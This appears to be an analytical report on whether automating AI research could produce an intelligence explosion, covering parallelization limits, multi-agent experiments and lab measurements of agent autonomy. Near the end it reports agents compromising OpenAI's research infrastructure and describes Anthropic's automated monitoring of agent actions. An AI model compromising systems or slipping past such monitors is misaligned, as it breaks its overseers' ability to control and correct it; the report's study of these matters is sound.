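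An elasticity of 0.25 conflicts with Kwa's lower bound of 0.5. In his calculation, it would mean that Anthropic's staff code about 270 times faster than before and spend 1.5% of their time on it. But Demirer and colleagues hold people's effort at the later stages fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move their hours to wherever they are most useful. An organization with a year to rearrange its work should look more like Kwa's case than a developer who has just installed a new tool. Kwa's bound would be lower, though, if much of Anthropic's new code is of little use. The evidence so far supports an elasticity below 1 in the short run, but it doesn't show how far below 1 it is for a company that reorganizes around AI.

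### Measuring how researchers spend their time

Records of how researchers spend their time could settle much of the question of how far the human steps limit the gains. In Kwa's table, when code output rises eightfold, coding takes up 17% of researchers' time if σ is 0.5, 50% if σ is 1, and 83% if σ is 2. Anthropic could therefore estimate σ by comparing the share of time its researchers spend coding now with the share before AI. If their time keeps shifting to reviewing and deciding as the models improve, those steps are limiting the gains. If the shares stay about the same, extra code is substituting for much of the other work.

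METR asked its survey participants how they divide their working time but hasn't yet had the capacity to analyze the answers. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly and to run the survey inside AI companies.

How researchers divide their time doesn't show how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. A researcher could spend her whole day deciding what to try next whether each project takes her four hours or four minutes. To measure the decline, companies would have to record the human hours that go into each finished result, including corrections and approvals, and compare them with the hours for similar work from before AI.

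It would take a while to distinguish a smooth rise from a coming break using such records. Suppose the human share falls from 50% to 40% in six months. If it keeps losing a fifth of what remains every six months, the next figures are 32%, 26% and 20%. If it keeps losing ten points, they are 30%, 20% and 10%. A year after the start, the two paths are only two points apart, which is probably less than the error in the records. After two years the difference would be obvious, but on the ten-point path the last human step would be only six months from disappearing.

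## What more copies and faster thinking add to research

Once no step of a research project waits for a person, a company can add research labor by running more copies of its best model or by making each copy think faster. Either method could add far more labor than hiring ever did. But a thousand copies don't make research a thousand times faster, and ten copies don't contribute the same amount as one copy thinking ten times as fast.

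### Why a thousand researchers are not a thousand times as fast

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many cars, because it can duplicate everything it did before. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that research doesn't work that way. A second copy of the same discovery adds almost nothing. If two teams both find that a model learns more when it sees reliable examples first, they have done twice the work to produce one result.

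Researchers duplicate work even when they can read each other's notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents working on libexpat, a software library that reads XML files. Two of them chose the same next step before either could see the other's attempt. After they noticed the overlap, one posted a note claiming a direction so that its teammates would avoid it. The note helped only if the others happened to reread it. Within 13 minutes the same two agents had built two features twice, and the second versions added nothing to the best score.

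Teams also have to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form nearly half a million, so a large team needs meetings, managers and written plans, which take time from research. And some steps can't begin until others have finished. In Trammell's example, a robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

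Economists usually represent these losses with one exponent, λ (lambda). N researchers working in parallel achieve N^λ times as much as one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 for research across the whole economy, so a thousand researchers achieve 178 times as much as one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6 for AI software, which gives 63 times as much. Both figures are uncertain because researchers getting in each other's way and ideas getting harder to find both reduce progress per researcher, and the data can't easily separate the two effects.

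### One fast researcher and ten ordinary ones

If a puzzle has ten parts, each of which takes a day's thought and depends on the answer to the part before, ten researchers need ten days, the same as one. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast needs one day. If the parts were independent, the ten researchers and the fast one would both finish in a day. So where thinking takes up all the time, making one researcher ten times as fast helps at least as much as having ten researchers, because the fast one can do ten people's jobs in turn, whether or not the steps depend on each other.

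Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he called the resource "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He noted that Intel could have afforded many more researchers but didn't hire twice as many to bring out new chips twice as fast, presumably because it expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones.

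Faster thinking helps less when researchers are limited by something else, such as access to instruments. Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a laboratory closes at night. Most do, so their researchers must be limited more by their own thinking than by their instruments. Astronomers already schedule every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would mostly not speed up their work. AI companies fall somewhere in between, because their staff go home at night but their chips keep training models.

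Forethought's formula for research labor multiplies thinking speed by N^0.6, where N is the number of copies. On a fixed stock of chips, the pace of research is the square root of this labor, which matches the simple formula for labor and compute with a = 0.5. The table compares three ways to get 900 times the working hours of one researcher.

| 900 times the hours, as | Labor after losses from working in parallel | Pace of research |
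|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 59 | 7.7 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 231 | 15 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 900 | 30 |

In the middle row, the 30 copies contribute a factor of 2.8 and the thirtyfold speed a factor of 5.5.

### A company with 30,000 AI researchers

The middle row is the starting point for a simulation in the same essay. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume that full automation lets an AI company replace each human researcher with 30 AI researchers, each as capable as that person and 30 times as fast. In their example, the company has 30,000 AI researchers, which together put in as many hours as 900,000 people. In its earlier essay, Forethought expected the equivalent of millions.

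Cost would probably not be an obstacle. Each of Wen and colleagues' copies cost $22 an hour. At that rate, 30,000 copies working around the clock would cost about $5.8 billion a year, although copies that think 30 times as fast as people might cost more.

How much would these researchers speed up software progress at first? Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
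|---|---|
| Five AI researchers guess the total effect | 10 |
| The same five guess the effect of each source of gains separately | 28 |
| Researchers guess how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them | 21 |
| *AI 2027*'s estimate for an AI that codes superbly but has less research judgment | 5 |
| The formula above | 15 |

The five researchers were guessing about AI progress as a whole, and their typical answers were 5 and 14. Davidson and Houlden doubled these because they attribute half of AI progress to software. For their simulation, they chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than most of the estimates. They went lower because weaker AI systems would have made many of the easy improvements before full automation arrived, so full automation would add less than the estimates suggest. This adjustment is a concession to the gradual view, and it seems right.

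By one measure, software currently doubles about every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies. An eightfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about 11 days.

### Whether the doublings get faster

After the first jump, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI labor, and when r is above 1, the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, so it finishes sooner.

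*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares gains in software efficiency to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI systems got smarter but took no less compute to run, their number would stay fixed, and in standard growth models a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential progress.

Davidson and Houlden start from data on computer vision, where Epoch AI had measured both research effort and results, and adjust the figure step by step.

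| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models smarter, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training, through better prompting for example | 4 |
| The stock of chips for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines with new, easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| The easy gains run out before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

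Every adjustment is partly a guess, and the final figure is close to the point where the conclusion changes. For the second row, experiments with small models suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden trusted the experiments more but settled on 2. If they had used 1.7, r would have been almost exactly 1. They allow for this uncertainty by drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

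Even an r well above 1 produces a milder acceleration here than in Forethought's earlier toy model. The extra labor counts as parallel copies on fixed chips, so doubling it makes research only 1.23 times as fast. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last, where p is λ × a, or 0.3 at the median. At r = 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, compared with 63% if labor counted in full. At the median r of 1.2, it takes about 97% as long.

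Software can't improve forever, so r has to fall. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first fully automated researchers would be 6 to 16 factors of ten less efficient than the best possible software. They suppose that training the first one takes 10^28 calculations, while a person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning, so AI would have about four factors of ten to gain before it matched people. They guess that people are another four to ten factors of ten short of the limit, since a brain sees little data, spends much of its time on irrelevant things and can't copy what another brain has learned. In their simulation, r declines steadily and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit.

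Their results, which keep the stock of chips constant, are given in years of overall AI progress at its recent pace.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They take seriously only the broad message that AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace over a year and might average more than ten times. Thirty times that pace would require a radically new kind of AI. A version of the model in which AI's help builds up over five years gave nearly the same chance of three years' progress in one year (59%) and a higher chance of ten years' progress in one (32%), though it also used more optimistic inputs. So a large explosion in their model doesn't depend on AI's help arriving all at once.

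Davidson and Houlden warn that the inputs could be badly wrong, especially the distance to the limit. Their scenario also has no pauses for people to understand what the AI has built, check that it is safe or consider the legal risks. A company that kept such checks would reintroduce human steps at the point where they slow research the most.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models more of the economy than earlier work, including gains that spread between fields of research and extra output that pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit.

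### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

In standard growth models, adding researchers always speeds up research, but each one adds less than the last. With Forethought's exponents, every doubling of the number of copies makes research 1.23 times as fast, whether a company goes from 10 copies to 20 or from 10 million to 20 million. Trammell finds this implausible. He thinks that at any moment, beyond some number of researchers, adding more contributes nothing because nobody can divide the work any further.

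What raises this number he calls parallelization technology, meaning anything that helps researchers split up work, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. A simulator of the robot factory would be one example, since engineers could test many changes at once without stopping the line. Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents are another. His rule is that the scarcer input sets the pace:

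useful research effort = the smaller of (research effort available, effort that current tools can organize)

Trammell thinks that in the past, the number of researchers was usually smaller than the number whose work could be organized, which would explain why economists could ignore the second number. Automation might reverse this. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain in effective compute could turn a company's 30,000 AI researchers into 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people and are much smarter. If the company's tools could organize the work of only a million, the other 29 million would repeat work or wait.

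What happens then depends on how quickly the tools improve, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as the research effort grows, they never get in the way, and the usual forecasts hold.
- If they improve faster than the technology being researched but more slowly than the research effort, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate further.

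In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. To tell which of the three cases applies, somebody would also have to measure how fast the tools improve.

Trammell also expects that replacing people with machines could bring a large, one-time jump in how well researchers can share work. New copies start with the same knowledge, need no education, and can pass each other code, experiment logs and other files that machines read directly. This is a separate reason to expect a threshold at full automation, since a company could suddenly put many more researchers to use. But the jump doesn't remove the ceiling.

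Identical copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to eventually train more variety into their models.

Forethought has a partial answer, because much of the labor its simulation counts as extra copies comes from smarter or faster AI. A ceiling on the number of researchers doesn't stop a company from replacing them with better ones, and Trammell himself lists growing intelligence as a separate source of acceleration. His objection therefore seems strongest against forecasts that rely on enormous populations and weaker against the first speed-up, which needs only 30 copies for each human researcher. Still, nobody knows whether present tools could organize even 30,000 agents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions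 a milder possibility, in which researchers first take the work that is easiest to divide, so each newcomer adds less but there is no hard ceiling.

### What happens when experimenters add agents

Several 2026 experiments gave the same problem to different numbers of agents. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) used 30 contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each agent had its own chip and added its finished solutions to a common pool. Free agents picked solutions from the pool to improve or combine. In another version, eight agents shared nothing, and the experimenters kept the best result. Scores are the percentage of human entries the agents would have beaten.

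| | After 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41 | 57 | 64 |
| 4 agents, sharing | 57 | 71 | 77 |
| 8 agents, sharing | 60 | 72 | 76 |
| 8 agents, not sharing | 55 | 64 | 65 |

The eight agents that shared nothing started fast but finished level with a single agent. Sharing added more than ten points. Going from four sharing agents to eight added almost nothing after the first few hours, and the differences were smaller than the three-to-four-point margin of error. The flattening is partly due to the scoring scale, since each additional point requires beating stronger human competitors.

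In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 agents, each for 12 hours, on 12 tasks that a computer can score, from speeding up code for graphics chips to writing formal proofs. The agents used a small open model. When they worked alone and only the best result counted, the first 20 agents brought 60% to 94% of the gain from 100. Diminishing returns are expected in this setup. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

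On four of the tasks, up to 100 agents also worked as one team with a shared forum. The team's score rose at first as agents were added, but it fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8–30%. Agents in a team copy whatever is working, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying spreads good ideas in a small team, but it makes a large team settle on a single approach too early.

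This looks like Trammell's ceiling, and dividing the same 100 agents differently raised it. But the evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues ran each large team only one to five times. The forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts for teams of 64 and 100, so a better forum might have prevented the drop.

The same experiments give less support to the idea that faster agents help more than additional ones. An agent that works twice as long takes about as many steps as one that thinks and experiments twice as fast. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, extending an agent's run from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100, while adding a second agent for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that eight agents working for 3 hours did slightly better than one working for 24, and the gap grew to 7.5 points when each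 side had 144 hours of chip time.

These results contradict Forethought's formula, in which one agent at eight times the speed is worth more than eight agents, probably because today's agents get stuck. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that progress flattened in teams whose agents kept their long working sessions, and that 30 more proposals per agent gained only 1.4%. On one task, a team whose agents periodically forgot their sessions finished 15% ahead of agents working in parallel. If agents learn to manage their memory better, the advantage of speed may return, since scientists build on their own work for decades. Until then, a forecast that thirtyfold speed would bring 5.5 times the pace of research may overstate the benefit of speed.

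Organization also affected results elsewhere, sometimes for the worse. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work, teams did worse than independent agents on all three reported tasks, because workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from each other only through it. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) also used a leader to guide its agents, but they had specialized roles and could learn from each other's results. They produced code for graphics chips that ran 2–28% faster than code from independent agents.

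Two studies used the training task from Karpathy's experiment and got different results. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* found no gain from four parallel agents. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents sorted themselves into teams for the model's design, its training schedule and the method that adjusts its internal numbers. They found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. However, the final models' error differed by only about half a percent, and the teams chose their changes using the same test data used to measure them.

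### Trammell's test on NanoGPT

None of these experiments measures how quickly the ceiling rises, which is what Trammell most wants to know. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to work on one well-defined research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. The experimenters would look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, then see how far that point moves with better coordination tools.

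The NanoGPT speedrun is a suitable existing contest. According to METR (2026), people compete to train a small model to a set level of accuracy on eight chips in the shortest time, and AI agents had earned credit for four recent contributions by April 2026. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours of chip time and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

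Experimenters could separate crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas by giving every group the same starting record and the same target, then comparing how long each group takes. The table shows what the rival views predict if ten agents need 40 days. The last column assumes, for illustration, that tools can organize at most 100 agents and that the number of chips grows in step with the number of agents.

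| Agents | Forethought's exponents, chips grow with agents | Forethought's exponents, same chips for all groups | Trammell's ceiling at 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 days | 40 days | 40 days |
| 100 | 10 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 2.5 days | 10 days | 10 days |

The last two columns end at the same figure, so in a test with a fixed number of chips, a shortage of computing power could look like a limit on how much adding agents helps. Giving every agent its own chip would avoid this. That would be practical with small enough runs, such as the five-minute, one-chip runs in *AutoScientists*, where a thousand agents would need a thousand chips.

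Repeating the test with better tools would show whether they raise the ceiling. If 1,000 agents then finished in 5 days instead of 10, the tools would have raised it to a little over 300. The experimenters would also have to record how much work went into the tools, because Trammell's three cases depend on how quickly that work raises the ceiling compared with how quickly a company can add agents.

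## How much research AI completes without human steps today

Thousands of fast AI copies are most useful when none of them has to wait for a person. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR each published measurements of how close AI research has come to that. Agents now finish a large and quickly growing share of the individual tasks that researchers give them, but people still choose the questions and decide what to do with most of the answers.

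### Agent-workdays and the "research intern"

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization ran its coding agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday its people put in, with OpenAI counting every eight hours of running time as a workday. Until June, the agents had run for fewer workdays than the people had worked. By the company's November report, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

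These figures measure how long agents run, not how much they get done. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of running time, often from several agents at once, and OpenAI hasn't shown that research output rose 3.1-fold. An agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in six hours. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but it also had more computing power by then.

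OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal, set the year before, of having an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition even if a person corrects it several times along the way, and such intervention seems to be common. In OpenAI's data for the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The research intern is therefore a milestone in augmentation. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would also work under human supervision.

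The company also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

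That last finding is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, which are fragments of text. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Agents could therefore make quite a few decisions using almost no tokens. OpenAI's explicit statement that people set the priorities is better evidence.

### Tasks that agents finish unaided

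The November report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, has a more useful measure, OpenAI's estimate of how often agents completed tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI produces estimates like these by having an AI system go through records of its researchers' sessions with agents. The system estimates how long a person would have needed for each task and whether the agent succeeded. The September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI has since updated the method, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

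Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably matters a lot. A program that crashes is easy to classify, but it may take months to tell whether a line of research is really a dead end. Any measure that includes only the clear cases will overrepresent work that people can check.

The percentages also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If they delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents complete 23% of all such tasks unaided, and if they delegate a fifth, agents complete 9%.

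The work researchers delegate also changes over time, as OpenAI acknowledges. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a team gave its agents only these two kinds of work, the overall success rate would be 36% if a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and 68% if four-fifths were, even if the agents had not improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would make the overall rate understate the agents' improvement.

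Some of the doubling since March is therefore probably due to researchers learning what to delegate. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the rate rose for both shorter and longer tasks, and proportionally more for the longer ones.

The spread from 25% to 79% is the best evidence so far that agents learn to complete some tasks end to end before others. They are close to taking over the monitoring of training runs for known signs of trouble, but people who write serving code still have to step in most of the time.

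### From single tasks to whole projects

A research project is a series of tasks, and one failure can hold up everything after it. If an agent has the same probability of finishing each task unaided, and the tasks are independent, its chance of finishing them all unaided is that probability raised to the power of the number of tasks.

| Chance of finishing each task unaided | 5 tasks in a row | 20 tasks in a row |
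|---|---|---|
| 46% | 2% | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Twenty three-hour tasks are about a week and a half of work for one person. At October's success rate, an agent would almost never complete all twenty without human help. A company can therefore give agents half of its individual tasks and still have people involved in practically every project.

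However, the calculation assumes that an agent gets one attempt at each task. If a program can tell whether an attempt worked, the agent can try again. If attempts are independent, ten tries raise a 46% success rate to 99.8% and the chance of finishing 20 tasks in a row to 96%. A company with enough chips can have ten copies make the ten attempts at once. Copies of one model tend to fail at the same things, so real gains would be smaller, but retrying still helps with any task that agents fail only some of the time.

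If an agent attempts a task ten times and there is no automatic check, a person has to pick one of the answers. Whether agents can finish whole projects alone may therefore depend less on how often they succeed than on whether a success can be identified without a person.

### Anthropic's ratings of its own work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and documents for July 2026 into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff do the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated each category on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

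No category reached level 5, full autonomy, in August. Claude led 26% of the work at level 4, in which a person still supervises, up from below 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. The index weights each task by the human working time it involves, according to The Rundown AI.

OpenAI's 46% and the absence of any 5s on Anthropic's index can both be accurate, because the two companies counted different things. If agents finish half of a certain kind of task alone and need help with the rest, OpenAI counts the successes as unaided, while Anthropic rates that kind of work a 4 at most. The rise in Anthropic's share of work rated 4, from under 1% to 26%, may overstate how much changed in six months. Many kinds of work could have been just short of a 4 in February, and a modest improvement would have been enough for all of them to reach it.

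In one of Anthropic's examples, the remaining human step was small. Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it and waited for her reply.

Anthropic supervises its agents mainly with automated systems. According to IT之家, one monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people. Because this second review happens afterwards, it barely slows research, but people see only a tiny part of what the agents do.

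Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, and that engineers were merging about eight times as much code as in 2024. These figures provide little evidence of how much work Claude completes end to end, because engineers direct and review most of that code.

Anthropic found that on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points from six months before. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude clearly finished the task without corrections. The 76% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic sorted sessions by how open-ended the task was, while OpenAI sorted tasks by length, and an open-ended task can be short.

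METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, even though no category of its work was fully autonomous.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much an AI can do alone. METR estimates how long skilled people take on each task in a large set, mostly by timing them. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of ten hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself might need twenty minutes.

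METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

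The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons changed much more. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

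Equal doublings of an AI system's time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 30-minute horizon to a 5-hour one is therefore a much bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

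METR's time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that AI completes half of all real projects of that length. OpenAI's data allow a rough comparison, if we assume that the odds of finishing a task unaided fall by the same factor each time its length doubles. The two bands in OpenAI's figures then imply that in March agents succeeded unaided half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes, and in October on tasks that take about 2.2 hours. That length doubled every five months, a little slower than METR's trend, and the October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

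*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at a higher standard of reliability, an 80% success rate. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared the length of task that AI completes at that rate inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates he derived from other benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

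Naam concludes that the well-known charts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. This is right about anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of project a company can hand over. But part of the gap comes from the measurements:

- METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a way to score the result. A researcher who delegates a task often leaves out things that a colleague would know, and the agent then needs a correction that has nothing to do with its skill.
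- OpenAI's percentages are for tasks finished without intervention. Sometimes a researcher steps in because she is impatient or has changed her mind, and nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded without her.
- The human times differ too. METR mostly times people, while OpenAI relies on an AI system's estimate of how long a person would have taken.

The time horizon also doesn't measure the work of setting the task. People at METR had to come up with each problem, write the instructions and decide what would count as a solution. In a company, people do these steps too. A model with a one-month horizon would still need a person to supply month-long problems.

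### Work that a computer can check and work that takes judgment

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes results from METR's latest tests, which included some tasks without a simple score. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff judged that none would be useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at work that is hard to score, but from a much lower starting point than in coding.

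Designing an evaluation is a good test because AI companies constantly need evaluations, and designing one has little in common with passing one. The designer has to work out what people want to know about a model, then notice how a model could score high for unrelated reasons.

Training methods help explain the difference. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to produce when a program can run the code or verify the proof. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI ability and found it in three, mostly in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much where correctness is harder to verify.

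Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The exact multiples depend on how much waste the original code contained, but AI now outperforms people on this task.

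To test models' judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took an unproductive direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model's step was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's was judged better 64% of the time by April 2026.

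These were moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so the comparison favors the AI. In another set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates are taken at face value, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions, which can't be true of good researchers. The results suggest that Claude is better suited to giving a useful second opinion than to replacing the researcher, although the improvement from 51% to 64% took only five months.

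The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report gave a similar account. They complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", meaning plausible work of poor quality. When OpenAI asked about a sample of the ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the main training stage of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

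### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics shows how far AI can go alone when a computer can check the answer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

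The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anybody could read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the day after its release. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's own computer checks for *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed the proof, along with a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first.

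Alpöge's guidance mattered most early on, and other people confirmed the result at the end. With a proof like this, someone has to check that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, which is much less work than checking the proof. Between the early guidance and the final check, an AI can discard any step that Lean rejects and try another without asking a person.

When a proof has no complete formal check, people have to do more of the work, including finding mistakes such as sign errors that a proof checker would catch immediately. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others.

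AI research falls between these cases. A program's speedup is as checkable as a proof. Checking whether a training method helps requires a training run, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. No program can determine whether an evaluation measures what its designers care about, or whether a surprising result deserves a month of work.

### The human steps that remain

People at OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the problems, set the agents' goals, judge results that no program can score and approve important changes. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so choosing among them has become one of the bottlenecks.

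People can also put human steps back. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depend on and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it tightened the rules for its Astra models in August, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week, but researchers used most of the freed chips for other models. A company that had removed people from its research entirely would have needed another way to decide to stop.

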